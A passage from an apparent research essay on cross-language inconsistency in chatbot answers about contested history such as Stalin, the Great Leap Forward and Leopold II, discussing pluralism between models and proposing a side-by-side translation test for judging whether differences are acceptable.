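Verdicts need separate treatment because historical research can't settle them. The model can still report facts about who holds which view, such as that many Russians respect Stalin. But somebody has to judge which sources are reliable, and Wikipedia's volunteers make that judgment separately in each language edition. If a developer relied on each edition's choices, the model's answers could again differ by language.

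Letting the order of facts vary between languages creates another problem, because order alone can make the same facts favor one side. A developer could keep the core facts intact and still end every Russian answer with the victory of 1945. One remedy is to count how often answers in each language end with a given fact. If 80% of the Russian answers end with the victory and 80% of the Ukrainian ones end with the famine, the order amounts to a verdict, and the developer should correct it.

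Lists of views can also mislead. Fisher and colleagues warn of long, tiring answers and of "both-sidesism", which treats a weak claim as equal to a strong one. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, which due weight would also require.

Getting a model to list several views is apparently easy. In a test by Fisher and colleagues, GPT-4o did so for 99.3% of questions about political opinions, though GPT-4o also did the labelling, and human checkers agreed with its labels only 75% of the time. It is less clear whether models list the right views. Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works on pluralistic alignment and related subjects and found four that tested whether models cover the range of views in a whole population, but none that tested this by country or for groups within a population. So there seems to be little evidence on whether a model would present the views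 that Congolese people hold about Leopold.

Developers could partly automate the search for contradictions. *Discrepancy Detection at the Data Level* (2025) describes a method in which a model compares answers based on texts in two languages and classifies them as consistent, contradictory or different for cultural reasons. The method would probably catch the contradiction between a Chinese answer that gave 15 million deaths and an English one that gave 45 million, but it seems less likely to detect that answers in one language always end with the victory.

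### Diversity between models

Chantal Mouffe, a Belgian political theorist, rejects the idea of neutrality and thinks democracy should make room for open conflict between political views. She calls this *agonistic pluralism*. Buyl and colleagues apply her argument to language models. They write that because nobody can define ideological neutrality well, governments could abuse rules that enforce it to restrict free speech. They prefer rules that require developers to be open about design choices and that prevent one or a few models from dominating. They add that, on Mouffe's view, the large differences they found between models would be healthy.

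Fisher and colleagues draw a similar idea from American law. In 1919, the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that the best test of an idea is whether it wins acceptance in competition with other ideas. Newspapers can together inform the public even if each one is biased, and the same might be true of chatbots.

Under this standard, a Russian model might say that Stalin made the country a great power, a Ukrainian one that he committed genocide, and an American one that he was a tyrant who won a war. Chinese and American models might differ on whether to give a death toll for the Great Leap Forward. A Belgian model might call Leopold a great king while a Congolese one calls him a criminal, but this requires a Congolese model that people use. Buyl and colleagues suggest that governments could encourage local models, especially where the main languages have little training text, but the Congo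 has far less money for this than China or the United States.

The standard doesn't limit differences within one model. A chatbot could praise Stalin in Russian and condemn him in English without violating it, as long as other chatbots did something else. Its leanings would just be harder to describe openly. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that lists a model's leanings, with separate labels for different countries and languages.

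Mouffe's theory is a poor defence of models controlled by censors. She distinguishes enemies, who deny each other's legitimacy, from adversaries, who contest each other's positions "within a shared democratic framework", as *High prevalence of antagonizing rhetoric in trending topics on Twitter/X* (2026) puts it. When a Chinese model leaves out Mao's famine because its developer could lose its licence, this isn't a contest between adversaries, because the people in China who would argue against the omission can't publish. The availability of different models elsewhere does little for a user who can legally reach only models with the same omission.

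Even where many models are available, most people probably ask only one. Vishwarupe and colleagues' objection to the opinion lottery applies here too, because a range of views across systems doesn't help a user who sees only one of them. A journalist or a suspicious student can compare chatbots in a minute, far less time than it takes to buy a second newspaper, but users who don't know that the answer is disputed have no reason to compare.

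Diversity among models is also easier to defend in their verdicts than in the facts they state. Buyl and colleagues' argument is compatible with all models agreeing on facts such as how many people the Soviet police shot.

### Comparing two answers side by side

Users usually can't see how a model would have answered the same question in another language. Guey and colleagues consider this the real problem. They write that hearing about Popov may serve a Russian user well, but nothing tells users that the answer depends on their language.

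This suggests testing any difference between two answers by asking whether the user would still accept the difference after seeing both answers side by side, in a good translation. The table applies this test to some invented pairs and to one based on the radio question.

| Difference between the answers | Would the user probably accept it? |
|---|---|
| Stalin: the Russian answer describes Butovo, the Ukrainian one the ban on leaving, and both give the full death tolls | Yes, since either answer would have been enough |
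| Stalin: the Russian answer concludes that he was good for Russia, the Ukrainian one that he was not | No, because the same model can't mean both |
| Great Leap Forward: the English answer explains what a commune was, the Chinese one doesn't | Yes, because Chinese readers rarely need the explanation |
| Great Leap Forward: the Chinese answer mentions "serious losses", the English one 15 to 45 million deaths | No, because the Chinese reader asked for a number |
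| Leopold: the answer in Brussels covers only his buildings, the one in Kinshasa only the rubber | No, because each leaves out what the other reader would need |
| Radio: the Russian answer names Popov and Marconi, the English one only Marconi | Yes for the Russian reader, probably not for the English one |

The radio example shows that the test has to be applied to both readers, because a difference that takes nothing from one may still deprive the other of something important.

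The verdicts in the table are guesses, since nobody seems to have run such a test. Researchers could do it by showing people two answers to a question they had asked themselves, and asking whether the first had left out or misrepresented anything they needed. Some people would object to any pair, because a model's answers vary even within one language. A control group would therefore see two answers that the model had given in the same language:

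effect of language = share objecting to answers in two languages − share objecting to two answers in one language

For example, if 35% of the first group and 20% of the second objected, the effect would be 15 percentage points. With 400 people in each group, the margin of error would be about 6 points.

Strong opinions would complicate the results. A Russian who admires Stalin might accept a flattering Russian answer and dismiss the critical English one as propaganda. Vishwarupe and colleagues note that human raters sometimes prefer well-written agreement to correct disagreement. Participants should therefore be asked about missing information rather than which answer they prefer. But a reader who doesn't want to know about the famine may not miss it, so some participants should have no settled view of Stalin.

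### Objections without a full reply

No comparison between languages, including the side-by-side test, can detect an error that both answers share. Conversely, Resck and colleagues point out that equal accuracy in two languages doesn't guarantee consistency. If a model gets 60% of the same questions right in Russian and 60% in Ukrainian, the share it gets right in both languages could be anywhere from 20% to 60%.

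Tests of actual models show that agreement between languages can be weak evidence of good judgment. In Barmettler's referendum test, Grok gave the same answer in all four languages for 83% of the votes, but much of that consistency may come from its tendency to vote no. In *The Alignment Veto*, an untuned version of Llama changed its answers least between languages, but it was also among the worst at matching what people in each country think.

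Shared errors are hardest to find where there are no records to check against. An unfounded estimate of the Congo's population in 1885 could spread to every language, and no consistency test would detect it.

Language is weak evidence of what a user wants to know, even combined with the user's location. Someone in Kinshasa who asks whether Leopold was a great king may be writing an essay on Belgian architecture, or may have lost ancestors to the rubber quotas. The chatbot could ask, but people who want a quick answer may find that tiresome. A shared core makes a wrong guess less harmful, since every user gets the essentials, but it can't make the answer equally useful to both users.

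A shared core could also spread an English-language view, though less obviously than identical answers would. If most of the research considered reliable is in English, due weight will favor the questions that interest English-speaking historians. Searching in more languages helps where historians have been able to publish, but it can't recover the views of Congolese villagers whom nobody interviewed.

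None of the standards determines which moral verdicts are reasonable. If a model reports the view that the suffering of Stalin's victims was justified by what he achieved, even with clear attribution, it presents that view as something a reasonable person might think, but leaving it out gives a false picture of what many Russians believe. Due weight doesn't resolve this, because reliable sources can establish how many people hold the view but not whether it is reasonable.
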